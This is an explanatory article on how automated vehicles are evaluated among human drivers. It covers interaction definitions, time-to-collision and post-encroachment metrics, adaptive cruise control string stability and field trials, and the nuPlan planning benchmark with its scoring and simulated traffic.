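# How automated vehicles are evaluated in traffic with human drivers

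## Automated cars among human drivers, and what an evaluation measures

An automated vehicle (AV) is driven by software, with or without a person ready to take over. AVs already share public roads with human-driven vehicles (HDVs), and researchers call this combination mixed traffic. Evaluating an AV in mixed traffic means finding out how it drives among human drivers, who watch what it does and may give way or keep going.

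*Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles* (Dong, van Arem and Farah, 2025) summarises the six levels that the engineering body SAE International uses to describe how much of the driving the software does. Level 0 has no automation. At Levels 1 and 2, the software helps with steering, speed or both, and the driver supervises constantly. At Level 3, the software drives but may prompt the person to take over. At Levels 4 and 5, it never does so, though a Level 4 vehicle drives itself only under set conditions.

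A car is on a motorway slip road, in a lane that will soon end, and another car is travelling almost level with it in the nearest motorway lane. If both hold their speed, they will reach the same stretch of road together, so one has to go first. The joining car can speed up and merge ahead, or slow down and merge behind. The driver on the motorway can slow down, hold speed or close the gap. Each driver's choice depends on what the other seems about to do.

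This is an interaction as *Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) defines the term, and later driving research has largely adopted that definition. Two or more road users interact when their behaviour can be explained by the chance that they are heading for the same space at the same time. They don't have to be on a collision course, because drivers often adjust long before that happens, but both have to adapt. If the driver on the motorway never notices the joining car, and the joining car waits for a space, only the joining driver has responded, so there is no interaction.

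That last condition is awkward to apply. A driver who sees the joining car and holds a steady speed to show that they will not yield is arguably interacting, but looks the same in a recording of the two cars' positions as a driver who did not see the joining car. Markkula and colleagues point out that the judgement depends on how much the observer can see, and in some cases requires a record of the driver's eye movements.

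### What the rules leave to the drivers

Right-of-way rules only partly determine how drivers should join a motorway. Under Rule 259 in *Motorways (253 to 274)*, a section of the Highway Code, the official British guide to road use, joining drivers should give priority to traffic already on the motorway and match its speed. The rule does not specify how small a gap is acceptable or what to do when the lane is full. The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* also states that the Code's rules "do not give you the right of way in any circumstance" and only advise drivers when to give way.

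Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) similarly point out in *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* that, when drivers change lanes in heavy traffic, the law forbids a collision but does not describe how they should cooperate or compete to create a gap. Drivers rely on informal norms for that, and a vehicle that follows only the written rules can confuse the people around it. Their example is an automated car that waits a full three seconds at a stop sign while other drivers wonder why it does not move.

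*A taxonomy of strategic human interactions in traffic conflicts* (2021) treats such an encounter as a game played in rounds. If everyone follows the default rule of priority, the game ends after one round. It continues if somebody departs from the rule or misreads the other driver. On the slip road, this might happen when the driver on the motorway brakes to let the joining car in just as the joining car brakes to drop in behind. Both cars are then slower but still level, with less of the slip road left.

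Drivers manage these interactions mostly through how they move their cars. They slow early and visibly to yield, and speed up or close a gap when they mean to go first. Markkula and colleagues classify such behaviour by its effect and find that one act can have several. A driver who creeps forward at a junction with a poor view changes the car's position, gets a better view and shows others that they want to go. A movement can act as a signal even if it wasn't meant as one, so an automated car that slows because its sensor data about something ahead is uncertain looks, from the next lane, like one that is giving way.

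Even deliberate signals can be ambiguous. In the studies that Markkula and colleagues collected, some drivers flashed their headlights to let someone else go first, and others flashed them to announce that they would go first. The other driver has to work out the meaning from the situation and from what the signaling car does next.

### The planner, the controller and the usual score

Automated driving software has traditionally consisted of separate parts. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists them as perception, prediction, planning and control. On the slip road, perception locates the other car and prediction estimates where it will be over the next few seconds. The planner then chooses a path and a speed, which determine whether the automated car joins ahead of the other car or behind it. The controller turns that plan into steering and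 acceleration. (Some papers use "controller" for planning and control together.) Many newer systems are "end-to-end", meaning that a learned model turns camera images or other sensor data into a path, or directly into steering and throttle commands. These systems still choose between going first and giving way, but no separate part of the software makes that choice.

A test of such software usually produces a score for one car, the ego vehicle, and the usual score counts three things.

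The first measure is collisions, typically reported as the share of test runs in which the ego vehicle hits something. Progress is how far it gets along its route. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) describes one version that compares the ego vehicle with an expert driver on the same route and gives it a full score if it gets at least as far. Comfort is how smoothly it drives, and the ego vehicle passes if its acceleration and its jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within limits. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) gives typical limits of 4 m/s³ for jerk and 3 m/s² for sideways acceleration. According to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), several benchmarks share a set of comfort limits that researchers originally fitted to expert driving.

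All three describe only the ego vehicle. Suppose it joins the motorway so close in front of another car that the driver behind has to brake hard. It has hit nothing, made good progress and given its own passengers a smooth ride, and the score does not count the other driver's discomfort. If it instead waits at the end of the slip road for a very large gap, it loses marks for its own slow progress, but not for delaying the drivers stuck behind it. These scores therefore leave open whether a vehicle that scores well on its own also behaves well among people.

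### Time to collision and post-encroachment time

Researchers can't learn much about everyday encounters from crashes because crashes are too rare, so they also measure how close two vehicles came to crashing. They use two measures very often.

Time to collision (TTC) is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. Say the joining car enters the motorway at 25 m/s (90 km/h), 20 m ahead of a car doing 30 m/s (108 km/h). The gap is closing at 5 m/s, so

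$$\mathrm{TTC} = \frac{20\ \text{m}}{5\ \text{m/s}} = 4\ \text{s}.$$

A time to collision (TTC) of four seconds means that two vehicles will collide in four seconds if neither driver changes speed or direction. TTC changes from moment to moment, and researchers often report the lowest value in an encounter.

The calculation assumes that both vehicles keep their current speed and course, which causes problems in two situations. The first is when one car follows another at the same speed. If both are doing 30 m/s, the gap is not closing and TTC is infinite, even with only 5 m between them. The second is at junctions. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) notes that TTC is much less valid there than for one car following another. If two cars on crossing roads are on course to miss each other by half a second, TTC is infinite until one of them slows slightly, when it drops to almost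 zero.

Post-encroachment time (PET) works better for crossing paths. It is the time between one vehicle leaving a shared patch of road and the next one entering it. If a car turning left clears the patch at 12.0 seconds on the recording and an oncoming car reaches it at 13.5, the PET is 1.5 seconds. PET requires no assumption about how either vehicle will move next, but it is only known once the encounter is over. It also does not show how the gap came about.

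In both cases, car A enters the shared patch and leaves it two seconds later. Car B is approaching on the other road at 15 m/s (54 km/h).

- In the calm encounter, B is 60 m from the patch when A sets off. Its driver does nothing and arrives after four seconds, two seconds after A has gone. The PET is 2 s.
- In the forced encounter, B is only 24 m away. At a steady speed it would arrive after 1.6 seconds and hit A. Its driver brakes at 6 m/s² for two seconds (leaving reaction time aside), which brings B down to 3 m/s with 6 m still to go, and then rolls on for another two seconds. B again arrives after four seconds, and the PET is again 2 s.

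Researchers have used 4 m/s² as a threshold for abrupt braking, according to *A Probabilistic Framework for Estimating the Risk of Pedestrian-Vehicle Conflicts at Intersections* (2022). The two encounters would look the same if judged only by their PET.

One remedy is to measure the braking that A imposes on B. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) introduces such a measure, the maximum required deceleration. When B is at distance $d$ from the shared point and moving at speed $v$, it would have to brake at $v^2/2d$ to stop just short of that point. The measure is the highest value of this required braking at any moment until A has passed. In the forced encounter, it is 4.7 m/s², at the moment A pulls out.

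The calm encounter still scores 3.75 m/s², because just before A clears the patch, B is 30 m away and travelling at 15 m/s. The formula assumes that B must be able to stop, even when B would arrive safely after A has left. B's actual braking separates the two cases far better, at zero in the calm encounter and 6 m/s² in the other. But it can also mislead, since a driver may brake for reasons unrelated to A. Using a time measure and a braking measure together seems safest.

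### Six kinds of test

Where these numbers come from matters as much as how researchers calculate them. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most realistic.

In an open-loop test, the tester shows the software a recorded scene and measures how far its proposed path lies from the one the human driver took, often as an average distance. The test is easy to run and repeat, but the software's plan is never carried out. As *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out, the software's choices cannot affect what happens next, so the test cannot measure interaction or recovery from a mistake. If the recorded driver joined the motorway behind the other car, a sound plan to join ahead of it counts as an error.

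In a closed-loop test, the simulator carries out the ego vehicle's plan, and each step affects what happens next. The simplest way to simulate the surrounding traffic is log replay, in which every other car repeats its recorded path whatever the ego vehicle does. *DriveE2E* (2025) uses log replay because it is realistic and repeatable, but lists the other cars' inability to react as a limitation. Once the ego vehicle departs from the recording, the other cars' movements no longer fit the situation. If it brakes where the recorded driver did not, the car behind may drive straight into it. Log replay produced many such artificial collisions in *ReactSim-Bench* (2026). It can also make the ego vehicle's driving look better than it is, because a driver who made room in the recording will do so again even if the ego vehicle cuts in aggressively.

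Alternatively, the simulated cars, or traffic agents, can react to the ego vehicle. A closed-loop test can then show how the vehicle and the traffic respond to each other, but the agents' responses depend on the model that drives them. Rahmani and colleagues note that popular simulators mostly rely on simple rules or on replay. Models that learn from recordings, by contrast, must predict how people would have acted had the ego vehicle behaved differently, which the recordings don't show. A planner may therefore do well in the test only because it suits the model.

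Driving simulators use real human drivers. In *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (2023), pairs of drivers met at a merge in linked simulators and could communicate only through the motion of their vehicles. Researchers can stage the same encounter repeatedly and observe both drivers. However, a simulator cannot reproduce the danger, so people may take risks in it that they would not take on a road.

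Researchers can also disguise an ordinary car as an automated one, for instance by putting dummy sensors on the roof and hiding the driver from view, and take it onto real roads. This shows how people respond to a car they believe is driving itself. Researchers cannot use the method to learn how any particular planner would handle the encounter, because a person is driving.

Recordings from public roads show real automated cars among people making ordinary trips. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* uses two such datasets, from Waymo and Lyft, which give the positions of the automated car and the traffic around it ten times a second. Researchers cannot rerun these encounters with one thing changed, and they can only infer what the drivers intended.

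Studies use different rules to find interactions in a recording. *InterHub* (2024) projects each vehicle's path five seconds ahead and looks for paths that cross. The study of the Waymo and Lyft recordings counts an encounter if the PET is under ten seconds and at least one of the vehicles changed speed by more than 3 m/s. Markkula and colleagues' definition is stricter because it requires both to adapt. The Waymo and Lyft study also smooths the speed data to remove measurement noise, keeping changes that last about two seconds or longer. This smoothing could partly remove brief braking, which may be the clearest sign that one driver forced another to react.

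## Adaptive cruise control in a line of cars

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) sets a car's speed while the driver steers and supervises, which makes it Level 1 automation. It holds the speed the driver chose when nothing is close ahead. When its sensors detect a slower car in the lane, it follows that car at a distance.

Following is simpler than merging because each car affects the one behind it but has little effect on the one ahead. A car with adaptive cruise control (ACC) can still make the drive worse for people further back, even when it follows the car ahead safely and smoothly.

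### Keeping a time gap

Most adaptive cruise control (ACC) systems keep a constant time gap, so the distance to the car ahead grows with speed (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025, *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*). A gap of 1.5 seconds is 30 m at 20 m/s and 45 m at 30 m/s. Human drivers typically keep a gap of one to two seconds, and the international standard for ACC recommends 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

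A slow response can turn a small change of speed into a larger one. Suppose the car ahead slows by 2 m/s and stays at the lower speed. With a time gap of 1.5 seconds, the following car should end up 3 m closer. If it slows 1.5 seconds after its leader, it closes by 3 m and settles at the correct distance. If it slows 2.5 seconds after its leader, it closes by 5 m and is 2 m too near, so it has to drive more slowly than its leader for a while to drop back. The next car must then respond to a larger drop in speed than the original one.

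A line of cars is string stable if a change of speed shrinks as it passes back from car to car, and string unstable if it grows. To state this precisely, engineers imagine a car whose speed rises and falls regularly with frequency $\omega$. If its speed swings by $A_n$ and the speed of the car behind swings by $A_{n+1}$, the gain is the ratio of the two, and stability requires

$$G(\omega) = \frac{A_{n+1}(\omega)}{A_n(\omega)} \le 1 \quad \text{for every } \omega.$$

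The condition must hold at every frequency because a real disturbance mixes slow and fast oscillations, and any oscillation with a gain above 1 will grow.

Suppose the gain is 1.1 and the first car's speed dips by 2 m/s. The car behind it dips by 2.2 m/s, a difference that its passengers would hardly notice. The tenth car back dips by

$$2 \times 1.1^{10} \approx 5.2\ \text{m/s}.$$

If a car slows by 2 m/s and each car behind it slows by 1.1 times as much as the one ahead (a gain of 1.1), the tenth car behind slows by 5.2 m/s. Each of these ten cars slows by less than 0.5 m/s more than the one it is following, and can hold its gap acceptably. If traffic was moving at 25 m/s and the growth continued at this rate, the 27th car would have to stop. With a gain of 0.9, the tenth car would slow by only 0.7 m/s.

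Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, use a common model of ACC that shows what determines the gain:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = k_1\,(s - \eta - t_h v) + k_2\,(v_{\text{lead}} - v).$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_{\text{lead}}$ is its leader's speed, $s$ is the distance between them, $t_h$ is the time gap and $\eta$ is the distance to keep at a standstill. The constant $k_1$ sets how strongly the car corrects an error in its gap, and $k_2$ how strongly it responds to a difference in speed. Leaving sensor delay aside, the gain in this model is

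$$G(\omega) = \sqrt{\frac{k_1^2 + k_2^2\omega^2}{(k_1 - \omega^2)^2 + (k_1 t_h + k_2)^2\omega^2}},$$

which stays at or below 1 at every frequency exactly when

$$k_1 t_h^2 + 2 k_2 t_h \ge 2.$$

A longer time gap or a stronger response therefore makes a line more stable. A car can fail this condition and still be "locally stable", Korbmacher and colleagues' term for a car that returns to its proper speed and distance behind a steady leader, so a test with one steady car ahead would not reveal the fault.

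### Road tests of cars on sale

Early simulations suggested that ACC could prevent congestion. Korbmacher and colleagues describe one in which Treiber and Helbing found that jams almost disappeared once 20% of cars had a particular ACC controller. Such results depended on assumptions about how ACC systems behaved, because manufacturers do not publish their software.

Gunter and colleagues therefore tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers, all widely available in the United States. Each car followed a lead car through a planned sequence of steady speeds, repeated rises and falls in speed, and sudden drops of 6 to 20 mph. GPS receivers recorded both cars over more than 1,200 miles. The team then added a delay to the model above, fitted it to each car's speed at its shortest and longest gap settings, and calculated whether disturbances would grow.

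They would grow for all seven cars at both settings. The fitted values give totals between 0.3 and 0.9 in the inequality above, well below the 2 required for stability, and the delay reduces stability further.

The researchers also checked this result with a real line of cars. Seven identical full-size sedans, all on the shortest gap setting, followed a lead car at 50 mph. The lead car slowed to 44 mph, and each car behind it braked harder than the one in front. The last dropped below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its ACC could operate, and the system returned control to the driver. The dip had grown from 6 mph to 25 mph over seven cars, an average gain of about 1.23 per car. The fitted model had predicted a dip of only 21 mph. The researchers ran this check on just one of the seven car models, so the conclusion about the other six is based on the fitted equations.

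According to the gain formula, an unstable system has a gain above 1 only for slow oscillations, so quick ones die out. This explains the results of an earlier test of a 2015 electric car. In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) found the car's ACC string unstable but calculated that lines of moderate length would still damp some disturbances.

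According to Korbmacher and colleagues' review, Makridis and colleagues also found instability in a test of five cars from four manufacturers, whose systems took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to respond. Ciuffo and colleagues, also cited in the review, found it in a test of ten cars in Hungary. Knoop and colleagues drove seven cars in a line for almost 500 km on public roads and found that lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable. Longer gap settings helped in several tests, but they did not make any of Gunter and colleagues' cars stable.

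According to the review, manufacturers put comfort in the individual car first, which requires smooth, gentle control that responds slowly. If so, the instability comes partly from designing for the kind of comfort that raises the usual score.

The newest tests of commercial systems in the 2025 review date from 2021, so they do not show how cars now on sale behave. More recent work has focused on designs for future systems, including cooperative ACC, in which cars also send each other their speed and acceleration by radio. The review reports broad agreement that cooperative ACC improves stability, but few cars have it. *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026) tested one such design in simulation. Disturbances grew along the line at a time gap of 0.2 seconds but not at gaps above 0.4 seconds.

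Gunter and colleagues also did not compare the cars with human drivers, and they caution that ACC may still amplify disturbances less than people do. Human drivers can amplify small disturbances into jams. In 2008, Sugiyama and colleagues had 22 people drive around a circular track, and a jam formed without any obstacle or bottleneck. Traffic researchers call such jams stop-and-go waves, because drivers brake as they reach the slow patch and accelerate as they leave it, while the patch moves backwards along the road.

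### One calm car on a ring road

Gains multiply along a line, so one car that strongly damps speed changes can offset several that amplify them. If nine drivers each have a gain of 1.1, a dip in speed more than doubles as it passes them. A tenth car with a gain of 0.4 would leave the dip slightly smaller than it began.

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tested this idea in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, using 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane ring 260 m around. They told the drivers to behave as in rush-hour traffic and to close any gap that opened. In one car, software could control the speed while a person steered. The researchers let a stop-and-go wave form and then switched the software on.

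The software held the car close to the average speed of the traffic. The controlled car let a gap open when the car ahead sped up, then let the gap shrink instead of braking when the car ahead braked. This gave the drivers behind it a steadier car to follow.

The researchers tried this in three runs. The table compares the period when the wave first appeared with the best period under control.

| Run | What set the controlled car's speed | Spread of speeds (standard deviation, m/s) | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Hard braking (events per vehicle per km) | Traffic flow (vehicles per hour) |
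|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 21 cars | Software, with a target speed from the researchers | 3.31 → 0.64 | 24.6 → 14.1 | 8.58 → 0.12 | 1,827 → 2,085 |
| B, 21 cars | A trained driver, with a target speed from the researchers | 2.36 → 1.19 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 1,828 → 2,008 |
| C, 22 cars | Software, with a target from its own recent average speed | 3.85 → 1.74 | 29.0 → 20.9 | 9.66 → 2.47 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

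In run B, a person produced much of the benefit without automation, which shows that the benefit came from the manner of driving. The target speed also mattered. In run A, the wave almost vanished at a target of 7.5 m/s but returned when the researchers raised the target to 8 m/s. The higher target was faster than the traffic, so the controlled car kept catching up and having to brake.

The setting favoured the controlled car because nobody could change lanes into the gap it left, and its influence eventually travelled around the closed ring back to it. The researchers also ran each version only once, and choosing the best period in runs A and B makes the result look better. On an open road the effect should fade with distance, because the human drivers behind the controlled car start amplifying small disturbances again. *Optimal Control of ODE Car-Following Models* (2025) found this in a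 simulated line of 20 cars, where one automated car cut the line's fuel use by 16% but had less effect on the cars further back.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

Several of the same researchers then tested the idea on Interstate 24, a motorway near Nashville, Tennessee. The trial ran for five days, ending on 18 November 2022, according to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a fleet of 100 cars, 97 of them Nissan Rogues, with modified cruise control and hired drivers who steered. A central server combined traffic data with reports from the fleet and sent each car a target speed, which software in the car adjusted to the traffic immediately ahead. On tall poles along about four miles of the road, 276 cameras recorded the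 path of every vehicle, so the researchers could measure the surrounding traffic as well as the fleet.

The automated cars made up only a small share of the traffic, and the waves did not disappear. Lee and colleagues had not expected them to, and instead give examples of local effects. In one wave on 16 November, two cars with the control on reduced the slowdown. It grew again as four cars with the control off passed through, then shrank when several more with the control on reached it.

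The researchers also compared 16 November, when the control was on for 38% of the fleet's driving time, with 17 November, when it was on for 78%. The large patches of high fuel use seen on the first day did not appear on the second. This is consistent with a benefit from the automated cars, but demand or drivers' behaviour could also have differed between the days. Lee and colleagues say only that the cars "may still have had some positive contribution" to energy efficiency.

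*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) gives a firmer number by following one car, a Toyota RAV4, through a single wave on 16 November. The car's software used the lowest of three accelerations, which were one that would keep it safe, one that would bring it to its target speed and one that allowed for what the car ahead was likely to do. The variance of speed was 52% lower among vehicles up to 400 m behind the RAV4 than among those up to 1,400 m ahead. Variance is the square of the standard deviation used in the ring-road table, so the typical swing in speed was about 31% smaller behind the car, at 3.1 m/s compared with 4.4 m/s ahead.

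The same wave passed unbroken through a lane without an automated car, which makes it less likely that the wave was fading by itself. But this evidence comes from one car in one wave, and the lanes may have differed in other ways.

*Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* introduces the trial's main papers, which appeared together in a 2025 issue of the journal *IEEE Control Systems*. The motorway still has stop-and-go waves, and nine weeks of recordings from weekday mornings in 2024 contain many of these waves. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses those recordings to study how much pollution smoother traffic could prevent.

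### Measuring the cars behind

The usual score would miss both the harm and the benefit in these experiments. At the average gain in the eight-car test, the first car with ACC would have slowed by 7.4 mph when its leader slowed by 6 mph. Its own record would not show that the seventh car's cruise control was about to shut off. On Interstate 24, people in other cars benefited most from the RAV4's steady speed.

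A tester can detect amplification with two cars by comparing the follower's swings in speed with the leader's, as Gunter and colleagues did. If every car in the line is the same, the gain for one pair is enough to predict what happens to a disturbance further back. In mixed traffic, each human driver adds a different gain, so the growth of a disturbance depends on the whole line and cannot be determined by scoring the ego vehicle alone.

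Testers also have to decide how much of the line to measure. Hayat and colleagues found a 52% reduction in variance over the first 400 m behind the car. The reduction was 22% over the first 1,000 m, and over 1,400 m the variance was 5% higher than in the traffic ahead.

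## The nuPlan planning benchmark

Road tests with lines of real cars are expensive, and each one covers a single simple task. To compare planners for city driving, researchers mostly use simulation and a shared benchmark, a fixed set of scenes with a fixed scoring method. One of the most widely used is nuPlan, described in *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024). It can surround the ego vehicle with cars that react to it, but whether a high score shows that a planner copes well with other drivers depends on how those cars behave.

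### From a recording to a score

The recordings cover 1,282 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The human drivers were told to drive naturally and safely. The researchers left out night-time and heavy rain because these conditions would have made it harder to locate other road users accurately. Software sorted the recordings into 73 types of scene, such as changing lane, starting a left turn or following another car.

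Each nuPlan test covers 15 seconds of driving, according to *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023).

1. The simulator places all the road users where they were in the recording, at their recorded speeds.
2. The planner receives a map, a route and everyone's movements over the past two seconds. It gets these positions directly, so it never has to cope with a car that the sensors missed.
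3. The planner returns a path for the next eight seconds.
4. A controller turns the start of that path into steering and acceleration, and the ego vehicle moves.
5. The surrounding vehicles move too, and the process repeats from step 2.

The tester chooses whether the surrounding vehicles in step 5 follow log replay or move at speeds set by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Pedestrians and cyclists follow the recording in both cases, because Karnchanachari and colleagues considered their behaviour too hard to model.

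At the end, nuPlan gives the ego vehicle a closed-loop score for the scene:

$$\text{score} = M \times \frac{5\,S_{\text{TTC}} + 5\,S_{\text{progress}} + 4\,S_{\text{speed}} + 2\,S_{\text{comfort}}}{16}$$

Each $S$ lies between 0 and 1. $S_{\text{TTC}}$ is 1 if time to collision (TTC) stays above 0.95 seconds and 0 otherwise. $S_{\text{progress}}$ is the distance covered as a share of the recorded driver's distance. $S_{\text{speed}}$ falls with the duration and severity of any speeding, and $S_{\text{comfort}}$ is 1 only if acceleration, jerk and similar quantities all stay within limits.

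$M$ is normally 1 but drops to 0 if the ego vehicle causes a collision with another road user, leaves the drivable area, drives more than 6 m against oncoming traffic or covers less than a fifth of the recorded driver's distance. Lesser faults, such as hitting a traffic cone, halve $M$. Researchers average the scores over all scenes and usually multiply by 100.

A planner that covers 80% of the recorded distance and does everything else correctly scores 15/16, or 94. If it covers the full distance but its TTC falls to 0.9 seconds, it scores 11/16, or 69.

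The rules on fault matter for interaction. The ego vehicle is at fault if it drives into something ahead or hits something stationary. It is also at fault in a side collision if it is at a junction or straddling two lanes. It is not at fault if a moving car hits it from behind, and the TTC measure also excludes vehicles behind it.

This makes sense with log replay, since a replayed car cannot brake in response to the planner's car. But the same rules apply when the surrounding cars can react, so the planner loses no points for a merge that forces the car behind to brake hard.

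### The Intelligent Driver Model

Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published the IDM in 2000, in a study of congested traffic. It sets a car's acceleration from its own speed and the car ahead:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\,(1 - r_{\text{speed}} - r_{\text{gap}})$$

The two amounts subtracted depend on the car's speed and on its gap:

$$r_{\text{speed}} = (v/v_0)^{\delta}, \qquad r_{\text{gap}} = (s^*/s)^2, \qquad s^* = s_0 + v\left(T + \frac{\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}\right)$$

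- $v$ is the car's speed and $v_0$ is the speed its driver wants.
- $a$ is the maximum acceleration.
- $\delta$ is an exponent that sets how sharply acceleration fades as the car nears $v_0$.
- $s$ is the gap to the car ahead and $s^*$ is the gap the driver wants.
- $s_0$ is the minimum gap, which the car keeps at a standstill.
- $T$ is the time gap.
- $\Delta v$ is the speed at which the car is closing on its leader.
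- $b$ is a comfortable rate of braking, although the formula can produce harder braking than this.

The first bracketed term lets the car accelerate, the second reduces its acceleration as it approaches its desired speed, and the third reduces it as the car gets close to the vehicle ahead. Karnchanachari and colleagues describe a planner built on the formula as essentially adaptive cruise control.

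Take a car travelling at 10 m/s with a desired speed of 15 m/s. Its leader is 20 m ahead at the same speed, so $\Delta v$ is zero. The maximum acceleration is 1.5 m/s², the exponent is 4, the minimum gap is 2 m and the time gap is 1.5 seconds. The desired gap is then $2 + 10 \times 1.5 = 17$ m, and

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = 1.5\left[1 - \left(\frac{10}{15}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{17}{20}\right)^2\right] = 1.5\,(1 - 0.1975 - 0.7225) \approx 0.12\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

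The car speeds up very gently because the gap ahead is slightly larger than the desired gap. If the leader were 2 m/s slower and $b$ were 3 m/s², the desired gap would grow to 21.7 m and the car would brake at about 0.56 m/s².

Now suppose a driver in the next lane wants to move into the 20 m gap, so they signal and drift towards the line. A human driver behind might ease off to let them in or close the gap to keep them out. The IDM car continues to accelerate at 0.12 m/s², because the formula's only inputs about other traffic are the distance and speed of the car ahead in the same lane.

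Once the other car has crossed the line, it becomes the leader. If it is 8 m ahead and also travelling at 10 m/s, the last term jumps from 0.72 to 4.5, and the formula gives a braking rate of 5.6 m/s², well above the 4 m/s² threshold for abrupt braking.

*When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov et al., 2025) describes two faults in IDM cars. They ignore a car that is trying to change into their lane, then brake too hard if it moves in anyway. A planner can take advantage of this by pushing in, since the car behind will always give way and nuPlan does not deduct points for the braking.

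### PDM-Closed

In 2023, 25 teams entered a competition on nuPlan. The organisers averaged each entry's scores from an open-loop test, a closed-loop test with log replay, and a closed-loop test with IDM cars. The winning entry used a rule-based planner, PDM-Closed (Predictive Driver Model), for its driving.

Strictly, the winner was an early version of PDM-Hybrid, which adds a learned component to PDM-Closed to raise the open-loop score. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) explain in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* that this component changes only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead. The controller uses only the first two seconds, so the car drives just as it would with PDM-Closed alone.

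PDM-Closed works as follows:

1. It finds a sequence of lanes along the route and takes their centre line as its path.
2. It forecasts where other road users will be, on the assumption that they all keep their present speed and direction.
3. It uses the IDM to generate 15 proposals, by combining five target speeds (20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the speed limit) with three positions (on the centre line, or 1 m to either side).
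4. It simulates each proposal for four seconds, with a copy of nuPlan's own controller and vehicle model.
5. It scores each proposal with a function very close to nuPlan's score and chooses the best. If even that one would lead to a collision within two seconds, it makes an emergency stop.

On Val14, a set of 1,118 scenes of 14 types, PDM-Closed scored 93 when the other cars replayed their logged motion and 92 when the IDM controlled them. Under the same two conditions, a planner that used only the IDM scored 76 and 77, and the best purely learned planner in the comparison scored 73 and 72.

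PDM-Closed does well on nuPlan even though no step in it accounts for how another driver might respond to the ego vehicle. One reason is that it chooses its actions by nearly the same criteria that nuPlan uses to score them. It also never changes lanes, so it avoids the situations that most need negotiation. Dauner and colleagues explain that attempted lane changes often ended in a collision while the car was between two lanes, which nuPlan penalises heavily.

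Most of the scenes also seem to require little anticipation. Without its forecast of other road users' movements, PDM-Closed still scored 86 among IDM cars, well above any of the learned planners.

Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that IDM traffic may give an unfair advantage to a planner that uses the IDM itself. On Val14 the advantage cannot have been large, because PDM-Closed did just as well with log replay. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) introduces interPlan, a set of nuPlan scenes edited to demand more from the planner. The ego vehicle must, for example, overtake a parked car, pass a construction zone or change lanes in traffic. PDM-Closed scored only 42 on interPlan, although this was still the best result.

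The open-loop part of the competition was an even weaker test of interaction. Dauner and colleagues built another planner, PDM-Open, which receives the centre line of the route and the ego vehicle's recent motion but no information about other road users. It had the highest open-loop score in their comparison, 86, while PDM-Closed scored 42. In closed-loop tests, PDM-Open scored 50 with log replay and 54 with IDM cars, partly because its small errors built up until it left the road.

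### Learned cars in nuPlan-R

To make the traffic more realistic, Peng, Yao and colleagues replaced the IDM cars in *nuPlan-R*, published in November 2025, with cars driven by a diffusion model, a learned model that refines random noise step by step, here into a path for each car. Unlike IDM cars, these cars can change lanes, edge around an obstacle or give way at a junction.

Only some of the cars react. For each surrounding car, the software calculates an interaction score:

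$$I = w_d\,e^{-d/d_0} + w_v\,\frac{|v_{\text{rel}}|}{\max |v_{\text{rel}}|} + w_h\,(1 - |\cos\Delta\theta|)$$

$d$ is the distance to the ego vehicle and $d_0$ is a reference distance. $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the car's velocity relative to the ego vehicle, which the formula divides by the largest such value in the scene. $\Delta\theta$ is the difference in heading, and the three $w$ values are weights. The cars with the highest scores, up to a set number, react, and the others follow log replay. This saves computing time and keeps the overall traffic close to the recording.

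The formula gives high scores to cars that are near the ego vehicle, moving at a very different velocity or crossing at a right angle. It is less suited to merging. A car level with the ego vehicle in the next lane, at the same speed and heading, scores zero for relative velocity and crossing angle. It may still qualify because it is so close, depending on the weights and on how many cars can react. An oncoming car across the road scores highly on relative velocity even if it will never be in the way.

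Peng and colleagues ran eight-second simulations in which a learned planner, Diffusion-Planner, controlled the ego vehicle. They compared the simulated traffic with the recordings to check how realistic it was.

| Measure | Log replay | IDM cars | nuPlan-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from recorded spread of TTC values (× 100) | – | 6.15 | 1.49 |
| Difference from recorded groups of paths | – | 2.52 | 1.84 |
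| Variety of paths (higher is more varied) | 0.988 | 0.841 | 0.987 |
| Surrounding vehicles leaving the drivable area | 4.36% | 0.0% | 4.79% |
| Collisions among surrounding vehicles | 0.40% | 0.17% | 0.44% |
| Collisions with the ego vehicle | 1.53% | 2.33% | 1.45% |

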